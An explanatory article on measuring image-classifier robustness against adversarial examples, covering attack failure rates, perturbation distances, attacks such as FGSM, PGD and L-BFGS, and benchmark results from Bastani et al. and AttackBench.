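# Attack failure rates as a measure of how robust an image classifier is

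## What the two measures are and what they can show

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Most classifiers today are neural networks. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues noticed that a network that labels an image correctly can mislabel it after a small change, often one too small for a person to see. Researchers call the changed image an adversarial example. A plainer name is "fooling image".

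A classifier's robustness depends on how many images have a fooling image nearby, and how near. Nobody can check every small change to an image, and checking at random hardly helps. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that errs once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the error. So researchers run an attack, an algorithm that searches for a fooling image near a given image. They report how often the attack fails and how large a change it needs when it succeeds. A success proves that a fooling image exists, because anyone can feed the altered picture to the classifier and see the error. A failure is harder to interpret, because the search may have missed a fooling image.

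Some papers also use "adversarial" for a different kind of image, which an algorithm generates from scratch and a network labels with confidence even though people cannot recognise it. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) distinguish this work as "purely synthetic" because it has no initial image. Neither measure applies to it, because without a starting image there is no change to measure.

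### What the attack works with

An image x is a list of numbers, one per pixel in greyscale or three per pixel in colour, on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 255. The network turns this list into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1 and serve as probabilities. The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit because the softmax preserves order.

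The loss L(x, y) measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training changes the network's parameters to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise it. To find such a change, an attack uses the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which has one entry per pixel value showing how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network.

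All this assumes a white-box attacker, who can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call this assumption conservative and realistic, because an attacker without access can often train a substitute network, find images that fool it, and use them against the original model. Carlini and colleagues add that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to less informed ones, but not the reverse.

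Three norms are commonly used to measure the size of a change to an image. The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. In a 28-by-28 grey image, the format of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale measures 784 in L0, 2.8 in L2 and 0.1 in L∞. Turning one black pixel white measures 1 in all three. An L∞ limit can therefore allow faint changes everywhere, while an L0 limit allows drastic changes to a few pixels. A failure rate means little unless it is reported with the norm and the perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attack may make. Carlini and Wagner consider no norm a perfect match for human judgements of similarity. Carlini and colleagues still defend using norms, arguing that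 a model that is weak against changes limited this way is almost certainly weak against realistic ones, though strength against the former does not imply strength against the latter.

### Two ways to set up the search

One formulation fixes the budget and looks for the most damaging change δ inside it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The other fixes the outcome and looks for the cheapest way to reach it:

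minimise ‖δ‖ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y

In both forms, the altered pixel values must stay within the valid range. The field has two measures because the fixed-budget form produces a failure rate and the minimum-distance form produces a distance.

The simplest fixed-budget attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived by treating the loss as a straight line. On a straight line, a change δ raises the loss by the sum over pixels of δᵢ times gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient's entry for pixel i. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the sum is largest when every pixel moves the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign:

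x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method computes one gradient and takes one step. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, it finds the worst possible change within the limit ε exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network is only roughly linear, and only over short distances, so one long step can produce an image that the network still classifies correctly.

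Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π moves any result that has left the budget back inside it. Under the L∞ norm this projection is just clipping. A pixel that starts at 100 with a budget of 8 may range from 92 to 108, so with steps of 3 it goes to 103, then 106, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108.

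PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and careful testers restart it several times. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of a few images, and the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that attacks using only gradients would not find much better maxima, but conceded that isolated ones might exist. The restarts could have missed such maxima, because the L∞ box around a single MNIST digit has 2^784 corners and 100,000 starts sample very few of them.

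Minimum-distance attacks must satisfy the constraint that the label is wrong, which gives them no gradient to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced this constraint with a penalty. As Carlini and Wagner describe the method, it minimises c·‖x − x′‖² plus a loss that falls as the network's output moves towards a chosen wrong label, and it repeats this for different values of c to reduce the distance. The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) instead starts at a distant image that already has a different label and follows the boundary between the labels towards the original.

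The distances found by a minimum-distance attack also give the failure rate at any budget ε, which is the share of those distances that exceed ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, plot robustness against ε in this way and recommend the whole curve because the curves of two models can cross. Getting distances from a fixed-budget attack takes repeated runs, for instance a binary search over ε for each image. Bastani and colleagues note that a single run of the fast gradient sign method gives no information about distance, because every fooling image it finds lies exactly ε from the original.

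### True distance, frequency and severity

Bastani and colleagues separated the quantity that a test is after from the quantity that an attack delivers. They call a classifier robust at an image x up to ε if every image within L∞ distance ε of x gets the same label as x. The true distance is the point at which this stops holding:

ρ(x) = inf{ ε ≥ 0 : the classifier is not robust at x up to ε }

Here "inf" means the greatest lower bound, in practice the size of the smallest fooling change. Two statistics follow, for an image x drawn at random:

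adversarial frequency: φ(ε) = Pr[ ρ(x) ≤ ε ]

adversarial severity: μ(ε) = E[ ρ(x) given that ρ(x) ≤ ε ]

The estimate of the frequency φ is the fraction of test images whose true distance is within ε, and the estimate of the severity μ is the average true distance of those images. A smaller μ means a worse classifier, because smaller changes can fool it. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency usually more important, and use severity to separate networks with similar frequencies.

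Two details of the definitions cause confusion. First, Bastani and colleagues compare the label of each altered image with the label the network gave the original, right or wrong, and average over all images. Most attack tests keep only images that the classifier gets right, and for those the new label is wrong exactly when it differs from the original. Second, *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) uses "adversarial severity" for the average true distance over all images, without the condition ρ(x) ≤ ε. The averages with and without this condition can differ a good deal on the same data.

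### Why the error runs one way

Nobody knows ρ(x) for a large network. An attack delivers a found distance d(x), the size of the smallest fooling change it came across, and one can set d(x) to infinity when it came across none. The found distance cannot be smaller than the true distance, because ρ(x) is the minimum over all fooling changes and the attack's discovery is one of them:

d(x) ≥ ρ(x)

So every image with d(x) ≤ ε also has ρ(x) ≤ ε, while some images may have ρ(x) ≤ ε and d(x) > ε. Counting over the test set gives

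attack failure rate = share with d(x) > ε ≥ share with ρ(x) > ε = 1 − φ(ε)

The right-hand side is the share of images for which no change within the budget fools the classifier. The failure rate is only an upper bound on this share. If an attack fails on 70% of images, the true share could be anywhere from 0% to 70%.

Further attacks can only lower this ceiling. The right way to combine several attacks is image by image, keeping the smallest distance that any of them found, as both Carlini and colleagues and Scionis and colleagues recommend. If two attacks each fail on half the images, the ceiling stays at 50% when they fail on the same half and drops to zero when they fail on opposite halves.

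Brendel and colleagues, for example, attacked an MNIST network that Mądry's group had trained for robustness, using 1,000 images and an L∞ budget of 0.33. The network kept 60.1% accuracy under PGD, 53.4% under a variant of PGD with a different update rule, and 49.1% under the Brendel group's own boundary-walking attack. Its true accuracy on those images at that budget is therefore at most 49.1%, but the test doesn't show how much lower it might be. The median L2 distance varied even more, from 3.24 with Carlini and Wagner's attack to 1.15 with the Brendel group's.

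A lower bound has to come from a certificate, which is a proof that no fooling image exists within the budget. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, divide the field's methods into attacks, which give upper bounds, and formal verification, which gives lower bounds.

### What a failure can mean

An attack can fail because no fooling image exists within the budget, or because one exists and the search missed it. Both failures produce the same entry in a table of results. Brendel and colleagues list the usual causes of a missed image: badly chosen settings, too few steps, and gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attack even though fooling images still exist.

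An attack can also fail because it optimises the wrong quantity, even if it does so well. PGD in its usual form maximises cross-entropy, which is only a proxy for a wrong label. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a logit of 1. At one candidate image, all nine other classes have a logit of 0.9. The correct class gets a probability of 0.11 and the loss is 2.2, but the label is still right. At a second candidate, one wrong class has a logit of 1.1 and the other eight have −5. The correct class gets a probability of 0.47 and the loss is only 0.75, but the label is wrong. An attack that maximises cross-entropy and returns its highest-loss image will choose the first image over the second, even though only the second fools the network. Brendel and colleagues, following Carlini and Wagner, instead use the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other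 classes, which changes sign exactly where the label changes.

Only the absence of a fooling image is a fact about the classifier. The other two situations are facts about the attack, and Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail only because of "a (correctable) error in how they are being applied." If the budget is unlimited, a fooling image always exists, because the attack may swap the picture for one of another class, so any failure must be due to the attack. Within a small budget, the failure rate doesn't show whether the classifier or the attack is responsible. Scionis and colleagues make this criticism of the standard test of 2026, in which a high score may come from a weak attack or from a strong defence, meaning a change to the model or its training intended to make fooling images rarer or harder to find.

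### Why both measures caught on anyway

Attacks take little computation. Bastani and colleagues estimated the distance for one MNIST image in about 1.5 seconds. Carlini and colleagues expect a white-box attack on colour images, with an L∞ perturbation limit of 8/255, to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, each requiring one gradient computation.

With the images, norm and budget fixed, each model gets one percentage and one distance, so the results also fit in a table. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, a 2018 comparison of 18 classifiers, used this pair, success rate and average distortion. Neither measure requires a proof of robustness. Carlini and colleagues preferred proofs where they were available, but in 2019 most methods for producing them needed networks built for the purpose, and verifying even a modest network that was not built that way was often infeasible.

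Such a table is a weaker comparison than it looks, though, because attack failure rates are only upper limits on robustness. If an attack fails on 60% of images for model A and on 50% for model B, the true figures could still be 10% for A and 45% for B. This can happen whenever the attack is better at finding one model's fooling images than the other's. Bastani and colleagues single out the worst case, in which developers train a network on the fooling images from one attack and then test it with the same attack. That attack finds fewer fooling images than before, but a different attack may find just as many as it would have before the training.

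### Failure rate, robust accuracy and sample size

Many papers report robust accuracy in place of a failure rate. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still gets right after the attack, so images it got wrong from the start count against it. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, state the link, which in terms of failures reads

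robust accuracy = clean accuracy × attack failure rate

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right before any attack. If a classifier has 90% clean accuracy on 1,000 test images, it gets 900 right. If the attack then fails on 60% of those, 540 are still right, which gives a robust accuracy of 54%. A classifier with 54% clean accuracy on which the attack always fails also has 54% robust accuracy, so robust accuracy alone isn't enough to work out clean accuracy or the attack failure rate.

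A test also covers only a sample of the images a classifier might be given. If an attack fails on 60 of 100 images, the standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 100, or 4.9 percentage points, and the 95% range runs from about 50% to 70%. With 1,000 images, the number Brendel and colleagues used, the range narrows to about 57% to 63%. Even an attack that fails on all 100 images is compatible with a success rate of up to 3% on the wider population.

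Sampling error can go in either direction, and testing more images reduces it. A weak search errs only upwards, and running it on a million images would make the estimate more precise without correcting that error. The one-sided bound holds exactly for the images in the test, but for images in general it holds only to within sampling error.

### A worked example, and a trap in the average distance

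This example uses five images that a classifier gets right, a budget of 8, and two attacks that both try to minimise the distance. The lower rows count only fooling images within the budget.

| | Truth | Strong attack | Weak attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Image B | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Image C | 7 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Image D | 9 | 10 | none found |
| Image E | 12 | 12 | none found |
| Fooling image within 8 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
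| No fooling image within 8 | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Average distance within 8 | 4.67 | 4.83 | 4 |

The failure rates satisfy the inequality. The strong attack's 40% equals the true figure, partly by luck, since at a budget of 9.5 its failure rate would be 40% and the true figure 20%. The weak attack's 80% is twice the true figure. The weak attack also found fooling images for B and C, but they were outside the budget.

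The average distances are misleading. The true severity is (2 + 5 + 7) / 3 = 4.67. The strong attack gives 4.83, which is slightly too high, as expected from a method that can only overestimate distances. The weak attack gives 4, which is too low. It succeeded within the budget only on image A, the easiest of the five, and needed twice the true distance to do so. Because it missed B and C, the average leaves out their larger distances. Someone who saw only the last row, and who knew that better attacks find smaller changes, would pick the weak attack as the better one.

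Two errors pull against each other here. Each found distance is too large or exact, which pushes the average up, while the images that drop out tend to be the hard ones, which pushes it down. Either can win, so the average over successes bounds the true severity from neither side. Without the budget, the weak attack's three successes average 9.33, against a true average of 7 over all five images, and the error is upwards again. (That 7 is the severity in Buzhinsky and colleagues' sense, against 4.67 in the original one.)

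A median avoids this problem if failures are counted as infinite distances. The true median is 7, the strong attack's is 7.5 and the weak attack's is 15. The order must be correct because raising entries in a list cannot lower its median. Brendel and colleagues report medians, and give no score when an attack succeeded on too few images for the median to be finite. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues apply the same idea at a stricter threshold, using the smallest distortion that fools the classifier on 90% of the images.

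The same problem occurs with real measurements. On LeNet, a small digit classifier, Bastani and colleagues measured a lower average distance with the weaker of two searches, 11.9 against 12.4. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, deliberately average over successes only, because "distortion makes no sense for a failure". They attacked an ImageNet classifier trained against the fast gradient sign method. That method fooled the network on 6% of images, at an average L2 distance of 6.40, and Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled it on 95%, at 6.43. A smoothed version of Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 75%, at 6.22. Some of that reduction in distance may be real, since the smoothed version needed much smaller changes at the same success rate on the undefended network, but the averages cannot show how much. Zhang and colleagues also plot, for each distance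 D, the share of all correctly classified images that an attack fooled at distance D or less. The denominator of that share includes failures, and the one-sided bound holds at every D.

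## The same networks under different attacks: LeNet in 2016 and AttackBench in 2025

The attack that drew attention to fooling images in 2013 had no failure rate worth reporting, because it never failed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would give an image x a chosen wrong label l. They used the penalty method described in the previous section and minimised

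c · ‖r‖ + L(x + r, l)

A large c keeps the search so close to the original that the label never changes. A small c changes the label but lets the image drift further than it has to. The attack therefore tries many values of c, a procedure called line search, and keeps the closest image that gets the label l. (The paper asks for the smallest c that works. Since c multiplies the distance, the largest one that works should give the closest image.)

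For each c, a standard optimiser called L-BFGS does the minimising, and the attack is usually called L-BFGS too. The optimiser uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, so it can take better steps than it could using only the current gradient. It would find the lowest point if the loss were convex, like a bowl. A neural network's loss has many dips, and L-BFGS can stop in one that isn't the lowest.

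Szegedy and colleagues ran the attack on several digit classifiers, on the ImageNet network AlexNet and on a network trained on YouTube images, and found a fooling image for every sample they tried. With no failures to count, distance was the only measure left. They reported it as distortion:

distortion = √( Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n )

This is the L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of pixels n, which allows comparisons between images of different sizes. For an MNIST digit, the divisor is 28. The last column below gives the averages converted back to L2.

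| MNIST model | Test error | Average minimum distortion | Same in L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Classifier on a 400-unit autoencoder | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

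Weight decay is a penalty on large parameters during training. The model with the strongest penalty needs the largest changes to be fooled, so distance alone would rank it as the most robust, although it gets a fifth of the test digits wrong. The distances are still small compared with random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused 0% errors in the network with two layers of 100 units, while the attack fooled it on every image with an average distortion of 0.058.

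In *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, Bell (2024) repeated the measurement by running L-BFGS against a newly trained network with two layers of 200 units. The average distortion over 900 fooling images was 0.089, which is 37% above the 0.065 in the table. The new network may have been harder to fool, or the new run of the attack may have stopped further from the minimum. The two averages aren't enough to tell which. Running a second attack on the same network would help, and Bastani and colleagues built another attack in 2016.

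### A search inside one linear region

Their attack uses a property of the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes a positive input through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A network made of ReLUs and linear layers can be written as a list of conditions. Each linear layer adds equations, and each ReLU adds the condition that either its input is at most 0 and its output is 0, or its input is at least 0 and its output equals its input. The last conditions require some wrong class to score at least as high as every other class. The smallest L∞ change that satisfies all these conditions is the true distance ρ. Finding it is usually intractable because every ReLU can double the number of cases to check.

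Bastani and colleagues consider only one of these cases. They feed the original image through the network, note which units are on and which are off, and search only among images that leave every unit in the same state. For those images the network is a linear function of the pixels, so the search becomes a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity under linear conditions and can be solved exactly with standard software. They save more time by trying only the runner-up label as the wrong one. They also start the solver with only the equations and add an inequality when the current answer violates it. Without this last step, one MNIST image took more than two minutes instead of about 1.5 seconds.

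The answer is exact inside the region, but the search ignores everything outside it. Take an image with a single pixel t, which starts at 0, and suppose the correct class leads by

3 − t − 2 · max(0, t − 1)

The ReLU stays off until t reaches 1, so the linear program searches only up to t = 1. The lead there is 3 − t, which never drops below 2, so the program finds no fooling image. Past t = 1 the lead is 5 − 3t, which reaches zero at t = 5/3, so the attack misses a fooling image just beyond that point.

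### Three attacks on LeNet

The test network was LeNet with ReLU units, and the images were the 10,000 MNIST test digits. Each attack could change each pixel by at most 20 levels on the 0-to-255 scale (an L∞ budget). The fast gradient sign method fooled the network on one image, L-BFGS on 1.32% of the images, and the linear program on 7.15%. The failure rates were therefore 99.99%, 98.68% and 92.85% for the same network, images and budget.

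L-BFGS succeeded on every image in 2013 because no budget limited how much it could change an image. The 2016 comparison also put it at a slight disadvantage. Pixels must be whole numbers, and rounding often turns a fooling image back into one the network classifies correctly, so Bastani and colleagues counted an L-BFGS result only if the wrong class led by a margin of 0.15, which could only lower its count. Regardless of the margin, LeNet's true adversarial frequency at this budget must be at least 7.15%.

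They then tried to make LeNet more robust by fine-tuning it (continuing its training) with fooling images added to the training set. They did this for two rounds with images from L-BFGS, and separately with images from the linear program. Severity is the average distance, in pixel levels, to the fooling images found within the budget.

| Network | Accuracy | Frequency by L-BFGS | Frequency by linear program | Severity by L-BFGS | Severity by linear program |
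|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuned on L-BFGS images | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuned on linear-program images | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

Someone who tested only with L-BFGS would report that fine-tuning on its images had removed a quarter of the fooling images. The linear program found fooling images for 697 digits after fine-tuning, compared with 715 before. If the two tests count as independent samples, the standard error of that difference is about 36 digits, so the drop of 18 could easily be chance. The network had learned to resist the fooling images that L-BFGS finds, but nearly all the others remained. Bastani and colleagues call this overfitting to the attack.

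Their own method deserves the same suspicion. Under each attack, the frequency is lowest for the network trained on that attack's images. With L-BFGS, it is 0.99% for the network trained on L-BFGS images and 1.12% for the one trained on the linear program's images. With the linear program, the figures are 6.97% and 5.03%. The fall from 7.15% to 5.03% under the linear program is far too large for chance, but the same attack also supplied the training images. L-BFGS provides an independent check, and under it the frequency fell from 1.32% to 1.12%, or 20 digits in 10,000, which is little more than one standard error. The linear program is clearly the better search on all three networks. It is less certain that training on its images made the network more robust, since a third attack might have found as many fooling images as before.

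In the same table, fine-tuning the network on linear-program images lowered the severity measured by the linear program from 12.4 to 11.7. A lower severity counts as worse, yet fewer images could be fooled. This can happen without any image becoming easier to fool, because severity is averaged only over the vulnerable images. Suppose fine-tuning pushed 212 of the 715 vulnerable digits past the budget and left the other 503 unchanged. If those 212 had an average distance of about 14 levels, removing them would lower the average from 12.4 to 11.7.

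Under L-BFGS, one of the two fine-tuned networks has a lower frequency and the other has a better severity. Bastani and colleagues also plotted the number of fooled digits at every budget. The network trained on linear-program images does better at small budgets, and the other does slightly better near a budget of 20.

A larger network, with 23 layers, did much worse on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 91.31%, but the linear program found fooling images within 20 levels for 61.5% of test images, at an average distance of only 2.82 levels. Fine-tuning lowered that share to 59.6% and raised the average distance to 3.88 levels, while accuracy fell to 90.35%.

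The remaining 38.5% look more like failures of the search than like robust images. If the budget had been the obstacle, many of the successful attacks would probably have needed changes of 15 or 19 levels, and the average would be well above 2.82. A search confined to one linear region can reach the edge of that region before it reaches the budget, and these regions are probably small in a network with so many units. Carlini and Wagner later attacked a different CIFAR-10 network in L∞ and reached a randomly chosen wrong label on all 1,000 images. The average change was 3.3 levels, so at most one image in six can have needed more than 20.

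### What to do with the failures when averaging distances

Carlini and Wagner report the average distance over successful attacks only, alongside the success rate, and their tables show how misleading that average can be. In one experiment on 1,000 MNIST images, they tried different functions for measuring how close an image is to getting the wrong label. One function used the gap between two classes' probabilities, and another used the gap between their logits. They ran each function with the easiest wrong label to reach, a random one and the hardest.

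| Wrong label | Average L2 distance (success rate), probabilities | Average L2 distance (success rate), logits |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 4.55 (80%) | 1.94 (100%) |
| Random | 3.22 (44%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| Hardest | 2.93 (18%) | 6.03 (100%) |

Reaching a harder label takes a larger change, so the logit column rises. The probability column falls because the difficult images drop out of the average, as they did in the worked example. In the bottom row, the function that failed on 82% of images looks twice as good as the one that never failed.

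The same paper's comparison of published attacks includes a milder case. On MNIST with random wrong labels, the fast gradient sign method, which takes one large step, averages an L∞ distance of 0.26 and succeeds on 42% of images. Iterative gradient sign, a forerunner of PGD that takes many small steps, averages 0.19 and succeeds on 100%. The better attack still has the lower average, but its average covers all images, while the other covers only the 42% on which the fast gradient sign method succeeded, which are probably easier than the rest. On the same 42%, the iterative attack would probably average less than 0.19, so the real difference between the two methods is likely to be larger than 0.07. With the hardest label, the fast gradient sign method never succeeds on MNIST, so it has no average.

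The median that counts failures as infinite distances avoids this problem. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues interpret it as the budget at which half the attacks succeed. On MNIST, the iterative attack has a finite median, but the fast gradient sign method does not, because it succeeds on only 42% of images. On CIFAR-10 the fast gradient sign method succeeds on 51% of images, so its median is finite but close to the largest distance it found on any image.

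A median is still only one point in the distribution of distances. Suppose one attack finds distances of 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 on five images, and another finds 4, 4.5, 5, 20 and 30. Both medians are 5, but at a budget of 3 the first attack fools the network on two images and the second on none. At a budget of 10, the first fools it on all five and the second on three. A success rate at a fixed budget has the same weakness, and Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that an attack may do well at one budget and poorly at another.

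The curve of robust accuracy against budget keeps all of this, though it doesn't fit in one cell of a table. It starts at the clean accuracy and steps down at each distance where the attack found a fooling image. An image on which the attack fails produces no step. A curve that levels off above zero points to a fault in the attack, since a large enough budget always allows a fooling image.

The area under the curve does fit. Up to a largest budget ε₀, it equals the average distance the attack found over all images, where failures and distances above ε₀ count as ε₀, and images the network already gets wrong count as 0. Unlike the average over successes, the area cannot improve when an attack fails on a difficult image.

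### Two attacks that look for the smallest change

A full curve requires a distance for each image, which minimum-norm attacks produce directly. DeepFool, published in 2015, is an early example. As Carlini and Wagner describe it, the attack treats the network as if it were linear, computes the smallest change to the image that would then produce a wrong label, applies that change, and repeats until the label actually changes.

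For a linear network the shortest route has a formula. Let g be the correct class's logit minus another class's logit. In L2, the distance to the border between the two classes is

|g| / ‖∇g‖

and the direction is against the gradient of g. DeepFool computes this distance for each wrong class and steps towards the nearest border. If g is 2 and its gradient has length 4, the step is 0.5. Because the real border is curved, g might then be 0.3 with a gradient of length 3, which calls for another 0.1. Once the label changes, the attack stops.

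This takes few steps, but DeepFool does not then look for a closer point on the border. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison, DeepFool and their own attack both succeeded on every image. DeepFool's average L2 distance was 2.11 on MNIST and 0.85 on CIFAR-10, while their attack averaged 1.36 and 0.17.

Fast Minimum-Norm, an attack from 2021, keeps going after the first success. It runs like PGD, except that the budget moves while the attack is running:

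1. Compute the gradient at the current image and take a step of a set length along it, whatever the gradient's own length.
2. Project the result back inside the current budget and the valid pixel range.
3. If the image fools the network, record its distance if it is the smallest so far, and shrink the budget to slightly below its present size or to the recorded distance, whichever is smaller.
4. If it doesn't, enlarge the budget slightly. Before the first success, set the budget with the same straight-line estimate that DeepFool uses.
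5. Reduce both the step length and the rate at which the budget changes, and repeat.

With a rate of 5%, a success at a budget of 8 lowers the budget to 7.6, and a failure at 7.6 raises it to 7.98. The image thus moves back and forth across the border between labels in smaller and smaller swings. The attack returns the closest fooling image it found, which may not be the last one.

### Every attack with the same number of queries

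By 2025 there were dozens of such methods, and their inventors had compared them using different models, measures and amounts of computation. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to test them under one set of rules. It covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six public software libraries and from the inventors' own code. The targets were five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, including one undefended model for each dataset. The project page and the paper both give a total of 815 comparisons, but the paper's breakdown of 510 runs on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet adds up to 650.

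Each attack gets 2,000 queries per image. A query is one forward pass through the network, which computes the scores, or one backward pass, which computes the gradient. A simple attack uses one of each per step, so it can take 1,000 steps. Counting steps instead would favour attacks that do more work in each one. AttackBench wraps the model in code that counts queries and stops the attack when they run out. It keeps the closest fooling image found at any point, whereas many libraries return only the last image. It also searches over perturbation budgets to turn fixed-budget attacks such as PGD into minimum-distance ones, so both kinds produce a curve.

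To score an attack, AttackBench first combines all the attacks in its pool, image by image, keeping the smallest distance that any of them found. This gives the lowest curve that the pool can produce for that model. Let A be the area under one attack's curve, A* the area under the combined curve, ε₀ the budget at which the combined curve reaches zero, and a the clean accuracy. Then

optimality = (a · ε₀ − A) / (a · ε₀ − A*)

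An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ gives an area of a · ε₀, so it scores 0. An attack that matches the best distance found for each image scores 1. Cinà and colleagues average the scores over all models and report this final score as a percentage.

In the previous section's worked example, the strong attack found distances of 2, 5, 7.5, 10 and 12 for the five images, and the weak one found 4, 9 and 15 and failed twice. In a pool of these two attacks, the strong one has the smallest distance for every image, and ε₀ is 12. Its area is the average of its distances, 7.3. The weak attack's area is the average of 4, 9, 12, 12 and 12, which is 9.8. The weak attack scores (12 − 9.8) / (12 − 7.3), or 0.47, although its average distance over successes within the budget of 8 was smaller than the strong attack's.

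The strong attack scores a perfect 1, even though the true distances for two of the images were 7 and 9 instead of 7.5 and 10. Optimality compares an attack with the best of its pool, not with the true distance. A new attack that finds smaller changes would lower the scores of the old ones. Over 100 implementations make a much better reference than two, but if all of them miss the same fooling image, the scores won't reflect it.

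These attacks had the highest scores:

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| L2 | DDN, 92.9% (tied with APGD) | DDN, 98.6% |
| L∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | Targeted APGD, 99.2% |

The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and its targeted form tries several wrong labels in turn. DDN raises and lowers its budget much as Fast Minimum-Norm does. Fast Minimum-Norm reached the top five on CIFAR-10 in L0, L1 and L2, with scores between 85.3% and 90.8%. Nearly all the leading attacks set their step length independently of the gradient's length, and none of the winning attacks uses the same step length throughout.

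No attack had an optimality score of 100%, so on some images even the top-scoring attack missed a closer fooling image that another attack found. Success rates barely reflect these differences when the budget is unlimited. In L0 on CIFAR-10, σ-zero succeeded on 100% of images and PDPGD on 99.5%, but their optimality scores were 98.4% and 39.3%. In L2, the Foolbox library's version of DeepFool succeeded on 98.6% of images but had an optimality score of 40.6%. It took 21 seconds, compared with 278 for DDN, because it stops at the first success.

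### One attack, several programs

Two implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. In L1 on CIFAR-10, the inventors' code for APGD scored 90.9% and the version in the library ART scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to a default setting. The ART version starts from five random points and the original from one, so the ART version ran out of queries on the first few perturbation budgets, before it could test smaller ones. With unlimited queries, the extra starts could only have helped.

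On ImageNet in L∞, the original APGD code scored only 39.1%, while the version in a library called AdvLib scored 97%. The original maximised cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib used a loss based on gaps between logits. Readers could miss both differences if a paper says only that its model withstood APGD.

AttackBench runs every program with its default settings, so an expert who tuned a low-ranked attack might get much better results than its rank would imply. This is probably true of the boundary-walking attack from Brendel's group. It beat PGD on an MNIST network in the group's own 2019 test, but in AttackBench the Foolbox version succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images in L2, even with no limit on the budget. Cinà and colleagues also found that the inventors' version crashes unless it is given a misclassified starting point for every image. They list further crashes in the TorchAttacks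 version of DeepFool and in Foolbox's Fast Minimum-Norm for L0.

### Combining the attacks in 2026

In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues, some of whom also worked on AttackBench, published a successor to it. They object that AttackBench judges attacks one at a time, though different attacks do best on different images, and that it gives every attack the same number of queries, though some stop improving after 100 or 200. Their method builds a team of attacks. It starts with none and repeatedly assigns queries where they raise the team's average optimality most per query. They chose the teams on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 queries per image, the average score on those 13 was 98.9% in L1 and 99.6% in both L2 and L∞.

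Giving an attack more queries sometimes lowers a model's measured robustness substantially. At an L1 budget of 12, one CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy was 7.0% after 4,000 queries per image, 4.9% after 8,000 and 4.4% after 12,000.

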